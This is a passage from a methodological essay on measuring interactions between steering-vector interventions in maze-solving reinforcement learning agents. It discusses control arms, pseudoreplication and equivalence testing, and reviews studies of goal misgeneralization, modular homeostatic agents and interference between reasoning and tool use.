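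Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*. They gave five language models programming tasks with added instructions about output format, persona and urgency. They compared the share solved under all three kinds of instruction with the share expected if the separate effects added up. One model, o3-mini, solved 59.8% without the added instructions, and individual instructions raised this by 20 to 30 percentage points. Three such gains would take the prediction past 100%, so they left the model out of the interaction analysis.

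The average interaction in the other four models ranged from −7.6 to +1.7 percentage points. It was negative in both models of one family and positive in both models of another, so a team cannot take its baseline from whatever networks are available.

The team should also train all the arms in the same period and with the same code. In the worm experiment of Anceschi and colleagues, 43% of the comparisons between groups of worms exposed to neither chemical showed a significant difference before any correction. If the team trains its control agents months after the test agents, a software update could produce a similar difference between them. Mixing the arms in the training queue reduces this risk.

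The arms can also share random seeds, so that each test agent has a partner in every control arm with the same architecture. Partners start from the same weights and, as far as the design allows, see the same mazes in the same order. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends separate seeds for the agent and the environment. With a single seed, two supposedly paired agents can start in different places and receive completely different data.

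### Choosing the two interventions

Intervention A adds the cheese vector and intervention B adds the corner vector. Both vectors are computed separately for each network, because networks from different seeds generally represent the same thing in different directions. The layer, the pairs of mazes compared and the method of averaging the differences stay the same for every network.

The strength of the interventions also has to follow a rule. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) analyzes the error in estimating a component's effect from an intervention of size ε. One part of the error grows in proportion to ε, because a large intervention moves the network into regions where its response curves. Another part grows as 1/ε, because dividing a small response by a small ε magnifies any error in the response. Here the curvature is part of what the team wants to measure, so the size of the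 interaction depends partly on the size of the interventions. When the response is smooth and the interventions are small, doubling both vectors roughly quadruples the interaction.

If the vectors are stronger in the test agents than in the control agents, any extra interaction in the test agents could be an artifact. To address this, the team could adjust each vector on a separate set of mazes until it moves the log odds by one unit on its own, or give the vectors the same length in every network. The two rules can lead to different baselines, so the team should choose one in advance and report the other as a check. It should also repeat the measurement at several strengths, since arbitration and a bent output curve would produce different patterns as A gets weaker.

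A further check in the maze experiment would replace the corner vector with random vectors of the same length and leave A unchanged. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of steering in a model that assesses hazards in images, uses a similar control, with 20 random directions scaled to the length of its steering vector. If the random vectors interact with A as strongly as the corner vector does, the interaction probably comes from disturbing the network and has little to do with a corner drive.

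### From four runs to an excess

At each fork, the team records the logits under all four combinations of A and B. The mouse should stay in place, because otherwise the four versions could be in different locations after one step, and the comparison would mix the effects of the interventions with those of location.

With *C* forks, the interaction for network *i* is

Iᵢ = (1/*C*) Σ꜀ [Y꜀(AB) − Y꜀(A) − Y꜀(B) + Y꜀(0)]

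where Y꜀ is the log odds of the cheese path at fork *c*. However many forks there are, each network contributes one number. The excess interaction is the difference between the average for the *n*_T test agents and the average for the *n*_C control agents:

E = (1/*n*_T) Σ Iᵢ (test agents) − (1/*n*_C) Σ Iᵢ (control agents)

The team calculates E separately for each control arm. The comparison with the blended controls should be the main one, because their baseline includes ordinary trade-offs.

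If the corner drive suppresses the cheese drive when the cheese is far away but amplifies it when the cheese is close, the two interactions may cancel when averaged over forks. A team that suspects this should define near and far groups of forks in its plan and calculate E for each. Choosing the groups afterward to get the largest excess would make a chance result look like a real effect.

The subtraction assumes that a network's ordinary nonlinearity is the same in both arms and that arbitration adds to it. But arbitration could change which units are active, and so change the ordinary nonlinearity as well. E is a well-defined difference between two groups of networks either way, but interpreting it as the amount of arbitration requires this assumption.

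### Why each network counts once

Testing one network at 100 forks gives 100 interaction values, but they all come from the same set of weights. If that network happened to develop a backup pathway, the pathway can affect all 100 values. More forks will give a more precise estimate of how this network behaves, but they won't show what the training recipe usually produces. The claim under test is about the recipe, so the team needs to test more networks.

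Treating repeated measurements as independent is called pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) illustrates it with a simulated wireless network that sends a million packets in one run. The run is "one experimental unit, observed a million times," and the remedy is to summarize each run with one number before doing any statistics.

Recent studies of neural networks follow the same rule. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026), which damages parts of networks to observe the effects, counts seeds rather than individual interventions. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats checkpoints, the copies of a network saved during training, as repeated measurements of one run.

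Reveron-Fonseca separated the sources of variation in the grid-world experiment. For *n*ₛ seeds, *n*ₘ mazes and *n*ᵣ evaluations per maze, the variance of an architecture's average score on a fixed set of mazes is

σ²(seed)/*n*ₛ + σ²(seed × maze)/(*n*ₛ*n*ₘ) + σ²(noise)/(*n*ₛ*n*ₘ*n*ᵣ)

The first term reflects general differences between networks, the second differences in which mazes are hard for each network, and the third chance within an episode. The first term is divided only by the number of seeds, so extra mazes and evaluations cannot reduce it. Detecting a 10-point difference in success between the two architectures would take 11 pairs of networks, and detecting a 5-point difference would take 43. Evaluating every network three times would reduce the 43 pairs only to 36.

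Reading logits at a fixed position removes most of the randomness, because a network without memory gives the same logits whenever it gets the same image. Differences between networks remain. Some mazes are also harder for every network, so claims about mazes in general need a good sample of mazes, and training more networks doesn't replace that sample.

Networks that behave identically can differ a good deal inside. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks trained to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were 100% accurate. To find the units that carried the answer, they replaced the activations of a set of units with those from a different input and checked whether the output changed to match. The smallest set that worked more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in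 nineteen and four in one.

They found similar variation in language models. Under a stricter threshold of 95%, some models needed two attention heads (components that move information between words) to carry the answer in a word task, while others with the same architecture and training recipe but different seeds needed three. In one of these models, the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training while accuracy barely changed, so a team should decide in advance which checkpoint it will use. These studies count components and don't measure how much I varies, but a network that spreads its answer over more units could easily respond differently to a pair of interventions.

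Many published findings about network internals have not been tested this way. *Position* (2026), an essay on the study of training, points out that researchers who find a circuit in the language model GPT-2 Small typically do not know whether it would exist in a copy trained from another seed. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for claims about circuits that includes comparison with null baselines and stability across seeds.

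For large language models, the necessary networks often don't exist. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) notes that developers rarely release versions trained from different seeds, and names Pythia and OLMo 2 as model families that researchers can use instead. Small agents need much less compute. Reveron-Fonseca trained and evaluated 188 networks on one laptop in about 30 hours, although the largest had fewer than 12,000 parameters.

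### A worked example

Suppose a team trains 8 test agents and 8 blended controls. Because A now strengthens the cheese drive, suppression by the corner drive would make the interaction negative. In these invented results, the interaction averages −0.9 logits in the test agents (standard deviation 0.5) and −0.5 logits in the controls (standard deviation 0.4).

The 95% confidence interval for the test agents runs from −1.32 to −0.48, so their interaction is clearly not zero. A team without controls might announce at this point that it had found arbitration. But the interval for the controls, −0.83 to −0.17, also excludes zero. The excess is −0.9 + 0.5 = −0.4, and its standard error is

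√(0.5²/8 + 0.4²/8) = 0.226

We multiply the standard error by 2.15, a figure from Welch's method for comparing two groups with unequal spreads, to get a 95% interval for the excess of about −0.89 to +0.09. The data are therefore compatible with a large excess and with none.

| | 8 networks per arm | 32 networks per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Test agents | −0.9 (−1.32 to −0.48) | −0.9 (−1.08 to −0.72) |
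| Control agents | −0.5 (−0.83 to −0.17) | −0.5 (−0.64 to −0.36) |
| Excess | −0.4 (−0.89 to +0.09) | −0.4 (−0.63 to −0.17) |

With 32 networks per arm and the same averages and standard deviations, the standard error is half as large and the interval for the excess no longer includes zero. If the true excess were −0.4, an experiment with 8 networks per arm would detect it about 37% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 22 networks per arm.

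Pseudoreplication would have made the small experiment look decisive. Suppose the team tests each network at 100 forks, where the interaction varies around the network's own average with a standard deviation of 1 logit. If the team treated the 800 values in each arm as independent, it would get an interval of about −0.51 to −0.29. That is less than a quarter of the correct width, even though the team trained no extra networks.

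Pairing the seeds could legitimately narrow the interval. If the interactions in paired networks correlated at 0.5, the interval with 8 pairs would run from about −0.78 to −0.02. But nobody knows whether two networks that start from the same weights still have similar interactions after training on different rewards. If they don't, pairing won't narrow the interval, so the team should not count on it when deciding how many networks to train.

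### Reading the outcome

If the large experiment finds an excess of −0.4 over the blended controls, that would support the claim that the test agents' training produces more interaction than training on one blended reward, for these two interventions and on this scale. Arbitration would be a candidate explanation, particularly if the excess also appeared against the other controls and varied across strengths as arbitration predicts. Any other difference between the arms that the matching missed could also explain the excess. An excess over the cheese-only controls that disappears against the blended controls would be much weaker evidence, since ordinary trade-offs could explain it.

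If the interval includes zero, the team has not yet learned much. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, stress that failing to detect a difference is not evidence that there is none. To claim that there is no meaningful excess, the team has to decide in advance how large an excess it would still consider negligible. It can make the claim if the whole 90% interval for E falls within that margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure is two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.

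Establishing equivalence takes many networks. In an earlier study, Knopov compared two training methods with only two runs each and found a difference of less than 0.006 on a score where the equivalence margin was 0.01. Knopov and Shvai calculate that such an experiment had about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence, and that an 80% chance would have required 12 runs per method even if the methods were identical.

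In the maze example, suppose the team regards an excess within 0.2 logits of zero as negligible. With 8 networks per arm, the 90% interval extends 0.40 on either side of the estimate, which is too wide to fit within that margin. With 32 networks per arm, it extends 0.19 and fits only if the estimate is almost exactly zero. The team would need about 88 networks per arm for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when the true excess is zero.

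Test agents could also show less interaction than the baseline. If they averaged −0.2 and the controls −0.5, the excess would be +0.3. This could happen because the test agents have two unusually separate drives, as in an agent that adds up its Q-values, or because the control agents have more backup pathways. The test agents might also arbitrate in the opposite direction from the team's prediction, so that a stronger corner drive amplifies the cheese drive and cancels part of an ordinary negative interaction. The result would count against the predicted suppression but would not distinguish between these explanations.

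Even a tight interval around zero describes only the average effect of the chosen interventions at the chosen forks. If two of the 32 test agents arbitrate and the rest don't, the average will hardly change, so the team should publish the value for every network. The average may also be near zero because the vectors miss the drives, or because the corner drive suppresses the cheese drive only above a strength that B never reaches. The known arbiters help test the measurement's sensitivity, since a measurement that misses a weak built-in arbiter could also miss a learned one. This check doesn't help if the blended controls have themselves learned to arbitrate.

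## A family of fifteen maze-solving networks

The study that first trained the cheese-seeking mouse comes closest to providing a ready-made set of test and control agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) wanted examples of agents that stay competent in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal there. They trained 15 maze networks with the same architecture, which has 3.5 million adjustable parameters, and the same reward for reaching the cheese. By design, the networks differ only in where the cheese could appear during training.

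### One reward, fifteen training regions

The networks are numbered from 1 to 15, and network *n* trained in mazes where the cheese was on a random free square of the top-right *n*-by-*n* block. The cheese was always in the corner for *n* = 1, while for *n* = 15 it could be anywhere in a block that covers 36% of the full 25-by-25 grid, or anywhere in smaller mazes. Each network trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

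During training, the cheese was always in the corner. When Langosco and colleagues then put it somewhere else, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner, because its training had given it no reason to tell the two apart. Agents trained with the cheese placed in a wider region got better at finding it anywhere in the maze. But they kept using location as a guide until the region was "quite large," even though a mouse that goes to the corner and stops there will often miss the reward when the region is wider.

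The same researchers had an easier time with CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs to the right to collect a coin. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing the coin itself. The two results are not directly comparable, because widening a region differs from randomizing a few levels. Still, the maze networks' long reliance on location makes those in the middle of the family plausible candidates for having two drives.

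### When the *n* = 5 mouse went for the cheese

Mini and colleagues chose the *n* = 5 network for close study because it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. They ran it in 10,000 mazes with the cheese placed anywhere. They kept the 5,239 runs in which the cheese was outside the training region and the paths to the cheese and the corner split at a "decision square."

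They then predicted the mouse's choice with logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of a maze by a weight and adds the results to get log odds. With only three distances as features, the regression was correct in 82.4% of held-out mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese." All three weights were negative, so the mouse was less likely to get the cheese when any of these distances was longer.

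| Distance | Weight | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right corner, in a straight line | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in a straight line | −0.516 | 81.7% |

The *n* = 5 mouse was influenced much more by the cheese's distance from the corner than by the number of steps to the cheese. If its only goal were to reach the cheese, preferably sooner, the number of steps should matter. Mini and colleagues also thought that the mouse responded to seeing cheese nearby, even when walls made the route long, because including the straight-line distance from the decision square improved their predictions. The evidence for this is weaker, because the straight-line distance and the number of steps from the decision square have a correlation of 0.886, and dropping the straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy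 in a second batch of 10,000 runs.

Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursued several goals depending on context. The regression shows that the choice between cheese and corner depended on the maze and was not just random. But it cannot rule out a single utility function that assigns less value to cheese far from the corner, though such a function would be strange.

Another single-goal explanation is that the mouse used the corner as a stopping point on its way to the cheese. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested this on one of Langosco's pretrained maze networks. They put the mouse in the top-right corner of a maze with cheese to its left. If the corner had been a stopping point, the mouse should have headed for the cheese, but its probability of moving down was about 51% and its probability of moving left was below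 10%. This was a single maze, so it only shows that the explanation fails in at least one case.

### The cheese channels and the two steering vectors

Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, or channels, each 16 by 16. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels while moving the cheese around and found 11 whose positive values followed it. To check that the rest of the network used this information, they replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from another maze. This changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

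They could also redirect the mouse by setting a single activation in one of these channels to a high value. They measured how well this worked by the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to each target square. In 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 over all squares when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they didn't find. Such spare pathways can produce a large interaction between interventions even in an agent with one goal.

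Mini and colleagues made their two steering vectors at the same layer. The cheese vector is the difference that cheese makes to the activations when the mouse is at its starting square. For the top-right vector, they edited a maze so that a path led to the extreme top-right corner, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the edited one. The formula in their main text reverses the subtraction and leaves the cheese out of the edited maze, which conflicts with their appendix. A top-right vector computed from that formula would also contain information about the cheese, so the code is worth checking before repeating the work.

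They tested the vectors at decision squares in 100 mazes and found a puzzling asymmetry:

| Vector | When added | When subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | No change in cheese-seeking | Much less cheese-seeking |
| Top-right | More corner-seeking | No reduction in corner-seeking |

Subtracting the cheese vector lowered the median probability of moving toward the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03. Turner wrote that he wished he knew why subtracting the top-right vector did almost nothing.

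The cheese vector's asymmetry has a partial explanation. Subtracting the vector often had the same effect on the mouse as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The vector may therefore control whether the network detects cheese at a particular place. If the network already detects the cheese, adding more of the same signal would change nothing. However, in some mazes, subtracting the vector had a different effect from hiding the cheese, and in the *n* = 6 network, Turner found a maze where adding it did increase cheese-seeking.

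No comparable explanation exists for the top-right vector. Mini and colleagues suggested that the network represents how high a priority the corner is and that the vector raises this priority. But then subtracting the vector should lower the priority, and the mouse should go to the corner less often.

If subtracting the cheese vector amounts to hiding the cheese, the combined intervention would be like adding the top-right vector while the mouse sees no cheese. The interaction between the two vectors would then measure whether the top-right vector's effect depends on the cheese being visible. Arbitration could cause such a dependence, but so could any shared processing of the cheese and the corner.

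### Are the two effects additive?

In a figure caption, Turner described the two vectors as having "roughly additive effects." Mini and colleagues claimed more cautiously that the vectors sometimes do not interfere destructively. When they subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

Their evidence for the combination is one figure, in which arrows show where the mouse tends to go from each square. They don't say how many mazes they tried it in, and their results for 100 mazes are for one vector at a time. They didn't calculate an interaction or make a comparison with a control agent. The figure shows that the two changes in behavior can occur together, but it doesn't show that their sizes add.

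At a typical decision square, the two vectors' effects on the probability of moving toward the cheese could hardly have been additive. Subtracting the cheese vector alone lowered the median probability by 0.78. Suppose the top-right vector alone would have lowered it from 0.81 to a hypothetical 0.50. Additive effects would then give 0.81 − 0.78 − 0.31 = −0.28, but a probability can't be negative. The effects could still be additive in log odds, but Mini and colleagues did not report log odds for the combination.

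The arrows could also look additive because the vectors act in different parts of the maze. Subtracting the cheese vector matters most where the mouse would otherwise turn toward the cheese. In one of Turner's mazes, the top-right vector mainly changed the mouse's behavior in the upper right quarter. If one vector has no effect at a square, with or without the other, the interaction there is zero even if the network arbitrates.

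The network's architecture makes this separation likely. Its early layers combine information only from neighboring parts of the image, so halfway through the network, cheese in the top-left corner can affect only 25 of the 256 positions in each channel. When the cheese is far from the top-right corner, the two vectors may hardly overlap at the layer where experimenters add them. The informative squares are those where each vector alone changes the choice between cheese and corner.

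We can show that this network is far from additive for at least one pair of interventions. Let A add the cheese vector and B subtract it. Together they cancel exactly, so Y(AB) = Y(0). Adding the vector alone had no noticeable effect, so Y(A) is also about equal to Y(0). The interaction is then

I = Y(0) − Y(0) − Y(B) + Y(0) = Y(0) − Y(B)

This is the whole effect of subtracting the vector. Estimated roughly from the median probabilities, it is 0.78 in probability, or about 4.9 in the log odds of moving toward the cheese rather than making any other move. Both interventions concern the cheese, so this large interaction does not require a conflict with a corner drive.

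*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a later study of the *n* = 5 network, suggests why some effects might nevertheless add up. It examines the last convolutional layer, just before the layers that choose a move, and finds channels that each seem to signal a direction. When the total activation in channel 121 is high, the mouse nearly always goes up. The study's hypothesis is that the final layers combine these signals and choose the direction with the strongest support. If the final layers simply add the signals, two interventions that change different signals would have additive effects on the logits.

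To test channel 121, the study used 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is usually a mistake. With the channel set to zero, the mouse found the cheese in 52% of mazes, up from 40%. These channels are hard to assign to one drive. For example, another channel promotes going right. When its activation was high at a decision square and the cheese was in the training region, the cheese was to the right 98% of the time. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went right 98% of the time, but the path to the right led to the cheese in 33% of cases and to the corner in 65%.

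The same channel can therefore guide the mouse to either destination. Two interventions this late in the network could interact because they affect the same channels, even if no process adjusts one drive according to the other. The cheese and top-right vectors are applied earlier, but their effects pass through these channels before the network outputs a move.

### Reading the family as controls

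The *n* = 1 and *n* = 2 networks come closest to corner-only controls, although they were rewarded for reaching cheese. Mini and colleagues left both out of their regressions because neither pursued cheese outside the top-right 5-by-5 region. Turner found that the *n* = 1 mouse never went out of its way for cheese and the *n* = 2 mouse rarely did.

At the other end of the family, we might hope that *n* = 15 would serve as a cheese-only control. To see whether the influence of the corner faded as the region widened, we can use the regressions that Mini and colleagues ran on the 13 networks from *n* = 3 to *n* = 15, with about 550 mazes for each:

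| Distance | Range of weights | Networks with a negative weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right corner, in a straight line | −2.286 to −1.212 | 13 of 13 |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | −1.606 to −0.276 | 13 of 13 |
| Decision square to cheese, in a straight line | −0.745 to +0.150 | 9 of 13 |

The weight on the cheese's distance from the corner shows no clear trend as *n* increases. It is −1.278 for *n* = 5 and −1.726 for *n* = 15, so by this measure, location matters at least as much in the network with the widest region. Small differences between networks mean little, though, because the weights also differ between analyses of the same network. For *n* = 5, the weight on steps was −0.577 in the main analysis but −0.348 in this smaller one.

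These weights are compatible with the earlier finding that agents trained with wider regions do better. A wider region could make a mouse more likely to go for cheese wherever it is, while distance from the corner still reduces that tendency just as much. Mini and colleagues did not report how often the other networks reached the cheese, so their regressions can't show whether this happened.

A negative weight also doesn't prove that a network has a corner drive. The mouse may be worse at recognizing cheese in places where cheese rarely or never appeared during training. Alternatively, *Localizing goal misgeneralization* guesses that the *n* = 5 mouse first learned to go to the corner, then learned to find the cheese, and that training ended before it lost the first habit. The *n* = 15 mouse could have kept a trace of the corner habit in the same way. Training on one reward did not clearly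 produce a single drive, so if *n* = 15 is used as a cheese-only control, the baseline could include some of the arbitration under study.

The family also has only one network for each value of *n*, so a difference between *n* = 5 and *n* = 15 could come from the training region or from the seed. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* describes more than 1,000 agents in a related maze task that had to choose between an object with the color of their training goal and one with its shape. Changing only the training seed could change which object an agent preferred.

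### Work since 2025

No one appears to have published a reanalysis of the fifteen networks since 2025. Newer maze studies train their own agents. Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote a new version of the environment with fixed-size mazes and simpler wall placement. Brown and Young used 8-by-8 mazes and penalized the agent 0.1 for every step that did not reach the goal. Neither set of agents can be added directly to the fifteen as extra controls, because the environments are too different.

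The nearest follow-up to the work on steering is *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town. Its agent plays Heist, a maze game in which the player collects a blue, a green and a red key to reach a gem. In a test maze without locks, where the agent could go straight to any of them, it went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Steering vectors like those of Mini and colleagues worked poorly. Adding the same number to every activation in one layer worked much better. When that number was +4.8, the agent went to the green key 94% of the time.

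A possible reason given in the thesis is that the agent used the same channels for all the keys and the gem, with the overall level of activation indicating which one to pursue. If agents with several targets generally share channels in this way, interventions aimed at two targets would act on the same units, and test agents could show more interaction than cheese-only controls without arbitrating between the targets. The thesis studied one environment, mostly at one point in training, so it is unknown how common this sharing is.

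### What could be run on these networks now

A first measurement can be made without training new networks. A public software package, *Tools for working with Procgen environments*, supports experiments in this maze, and Turner loaded other networks from the family and reran the same analysis. A team could put the mouse at the decision square in 100 mazes, subtract the cheese vector as intervention A, add the top-right vector as intervention B, and record the logits under all four combinations. Doing this for all fifteen networks would take only 6,000 passes through a network and would produce the first published value of I for these two vectors.

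The team would have to be careful about the logits. As Trim and Grayston point out, each network has 15 outputs for only five moves. Three of them mean "right" and one means "up," so the log odds of going right rather than up are

log(exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂) + exp(*r*₃)) − *u*

where *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ are the scores of the three "right" outputs and *u* is the score of the "up" output. This sum is itself nonlinear. Suppose all four scores start at 0, A adds 2 to *r*₁, and B adds 2 to *r*₂. The log odds are 1.10 with neither intervention, 2.24 with either one alone and 2.76 with both, so the interaction is 2.76 − 2.24 − 2.24 + 1.10 = −0.62. No drives are involved. The team should therefore also report the interaction for each output separately.

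The *n* = 1 network would be a nearly useless baseline for the *n* = 5 network. If cheese never affects the *n* = 1 mouse's moves, subtracting the cheese vector should change nothing, with or without the top-right vector. The baseline would then be zero, and any interaction in the *n* = 5 network would count as excess. A true cheese-only agent could cause the same problem if the top-right vector had no effect on it. Interaction might therefore be highest in the middle of the family simply because both vectors affect behavior there.

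A fairer comparison would include only networks in which each vector, suitably scaled, can move the log odds by one unit on its own. The scale will probably have to differ between networks. When Turner subtracted the cheese vector at the usual strength in the *n* = 14 network, the mouse began to avoid the cheese slightly, and he suggested that subtracting less might work better. He tested only the cheese vector across the family, so the team would first have to find out which networks the top-right vector works in.

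Random vectors may not be a suitable check here, because adding random numbers of about the same size as the cheese vector's entries to the *n* = 5 network made the mouse's movements incoherent. A vector from another small edit to the maze, such as moving a wall far from both the cheese and the corner, might disturb the network more realistically.

With one value of I per network, the team could look for a trend from *n* = 3 to *n* = 15. A straight-line fit would have an 80% chance of detecting a trend only if the interaction changed by about 1.4 logits over that range, which is more than three times the excess of 0.4 in the earlier worked example. This assumes that both vectors worked in all 13 networks and that the interaction varied between networks with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, as in that example. Even a clear trend would show only that interaction varies with the training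 region, since all fifteen networks had the same reward and none had a separately rewarded second target.

Separating the effect of the region from that of the seed would require training new networks. Each takes 30 hours on one graphics processor of the kind that Langosco and colleagues used, so training 8 networks with *n* = 5 and 8 with the cheese anywhere in the maze would take 480 hours, and training 32 of each would take 1,920 hours.

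## Agents trained on separate or combined rewards

All fifteen maze networks had the same reward, so they can't show what changes when experimenters reward two things separately. A few studies have varied the structure of the reward, or kept the reward fixed and varied which parts of an agent learn from it. None measured an excess interaction, but one found that disturbing a single need upset the others more in an agent with one combined objective than in one with several separate objectives.

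### Four needs in a grid world

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Zack Dulberg and colleagues put an agent with four bodily needs in a grid world. Each need had a level that started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 per step, with a target of 5. Each of four resources was concentrated in a different part of the grid. Staying near one resource raised the matching level while the other three kept falling, so the agent had to keep moving between resources. It could see the resources in the 3-by-3 block of squares around it and its own four levels. The agent learned during a single run of 30,000 steps.

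They compared two agents that both learned by Q-learning. The unified agent had one network and one combined reward. If *g*ᵢ is the gap between need *i* and its target, the agent's distance from its ideal state was

D = √(*g*₁⁴ + *g*₂⁴ + *g*₃⁴ + *g*₄⁴)

and its reward at each step was the amount by which D fell. The modular agent had four networks, each rewarded only for reducing the gap in its own need, measured as *g*ᵢ². It added up the four networks' Q-values and usually took the action with the highest total, as in Q-decomposition. The unified agent's network had 1,024 units in each hidden layer and the modular agent's networks had 500, which gave both agents 1.09 million parameters in total.

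Agents of this kind normally take random actions early in training to explore their environment. When Dulberg and colleagues varied the length of this random phase, the unified agent did better with a longer one. With a random phase of only one step, the modular agent did at least as well as the best unified agents. They hypothesize that the modules explore for one another, so when the agent heads for water, the food module also learns about places it would not have favored.

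Halfway through the run, the fourth level was fixed at 20, a value new to every network. In 50 runs of each agent, this disrupted the unified agent's control of the other three levels, and the agent did not clearly recover. The modular agent kept the three levels steady.

The agent with one objective therefore showed more spillover between needs, so an observer who treated spillover as a sign of competing drives would have identified the wrong agent as having them.

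### Where the spillover came from

Some of the disruption follows from the reward formula. Suppose three needs are at their targets and the fourth is short by 1. Closing that gap normally reduces D from 1 to 0, for a reward of 1. If another level is stuck at 20, its gap is 15, and 15⁴ is 50,625. Closing the same gap of 1 then earns only √50,626 − √50,625, or about 0.002. The unified agent was still learning, but it received almost no reward for meeting its other needs. This is an extreme case of the trade-off between water and salt described in the theory section. In the modular agent, the module for the stuck level received no reward, but the rewards for the other three modules were unchanged.

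The unfamiliar input could also have contributed. All four of the modular agent's modules saw every level, including the 20, but the other three modules had 15,000 steps to learn that the fourth level didn't affect their own rewards. Freezing both agents' weights just before the change would show how much the input matters, because the agents could no longer learn from the new rewards.

The two agents' rewards also measured different things. The four modular rewards add up to the fall in the sum of squares, *g*₁² + *g*₂² + *g*₃² + *g*₄², which is not the same as the fall in D. At the start of the run, when every gap was 4.5, the sum of squares was 81 and D was 40.5. A unified agent rewarded for reducing the sum of squares would be a better match for the modular agent, and the stuck level would not have weakened its other rewards.

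Even then, one agent would have one network and the other four. Testing a single network with shared early layers and a separate output for each need would help show whether the modular agent's robustness comes from its separate rewards or its separate networks. The modular agent had also reached steady control sooner, even though Dulberg and colleagues had tuned the discount factor for the unified agent, so the two may not have been equally competent when the disturbance came.

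A follow-up in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), tested modular agents in a wider range of environments. The agents coped well with changing conditions and larger numbers of needs. The paper's supporting analysis attributed this to their built-in exploration and more efficient representations. If exploration is the main reason, the advantage may depend on continued learning and could shrink in an experiment that freezes the networks before intervening.

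*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* cites both studies as evidence for keeping objectives separate. They are good evidence that a modular agent can adapt better, but weaker evidence about interaction, because fixing one level is a single intervention. To test for an interaction, the experimenters would also have to lower the first level, for example from 5 to 2, both with and without fixing the fourth at 20. They could then measure, in each case, how much more the agent values moving toward the first resource than moving away from it.

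The modular agent might show an interaction in this test too, even though it adds up its Q-values. Every module receives all four levels, so each change would affect all four modules.

### Two skills and one reward

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, kept the architecture fixed and calculated the interaction between two skills, reasoning and using a search tool. Their language models answered questions by alternating between written reasoning and queries to a search engine. The only reward was for a correct final answer, so each model had a single training objective, which both skills served.

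During reinforcement learning, every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model writes contributes a gradient, which is a direction in which to adjust the parameters. Li and colleagues used gradient masking, which multiplies the contributions of some tokens by zero. By masking either the queries or the reasoning, they trained specialized versions of the same model. They created two more variants by switching between models while answering a question:

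| Variant | Reasoning comes from | Queries come from |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Original model | Original model |
| Reasoning-trained | Model trained on reasoning tokens | The same model |
| Tool-trained | Model trained on query tokens | The same model |
| Unified | Model trained on all tokens | The same model |
| Reasoning hybrid | Reasoning-trained model | Original model |
| Tool hybrid | Original model | Tool-trained model |

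The three trained models had the same starting weights, architecture, training questions and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Each variant answered every test question 50 times. If *s* is a variant's chance of answering a given question correctly, their method, Capability Effect Attribution, assumes that

log(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = λ₁*x*₁ + λ₂*x*₂ + λ₃*x*₃ + λ₁₂*x*₁₂ + λ₁₃*x*₁₃ + λ₂₃*x*₂₃

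Here *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are 1 if the variant has the base model's abilities, tool training and reasoning training, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The paired terms, such as *x*₂₃, are 1 if training optimized the two together in the same weights. All six terms are 1 for the unified model. For each question, the six variants give six equations, which determine the six values of λ.

The coefficient for reasoning and tool use, λ₂₃, was negative for most questions in models of 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters from two families. Li and colleagues conclude that the two skills interfere with each other when the same weights learn both.

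Only four of the variants affect this coefficient. Writing *z* for a variant's log odds of a correct answer, the equations reduce to

λ₂₃ = *z*(unified) − *z*(reasoning-trained) − *z*(tool-trained) + *z*(base)

This is the interaction I from the maze example, with two kinds of training in place of two steering vectors.

Mostly negative interactions can appear in agents that have only ever had one reward, which is a good reason to measure a baseline. The size of λ₂₃ can't serve as that baseline, because the interaction between two kinds of training, which change how a network develops, need not be similar to the interaction between two steering vectors, which change the activations of a finished network.

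### What six equations cannot test

Six independent equations in six unknowns have exactly one solution. The formula therefore fits every question perfectly, even if its assumptions are wrong, and no data are left to test it.

In an appendix, Li and colleagues assume that the extra effect of having all three abilities together is about zero, citing a regression textbook. The unified model is the only variant with both kinds of training, so any such effect would be included in λ₂₃. They also treat two abilities as jointly optimized whenever both are present, but this isn't true of the hybrids.

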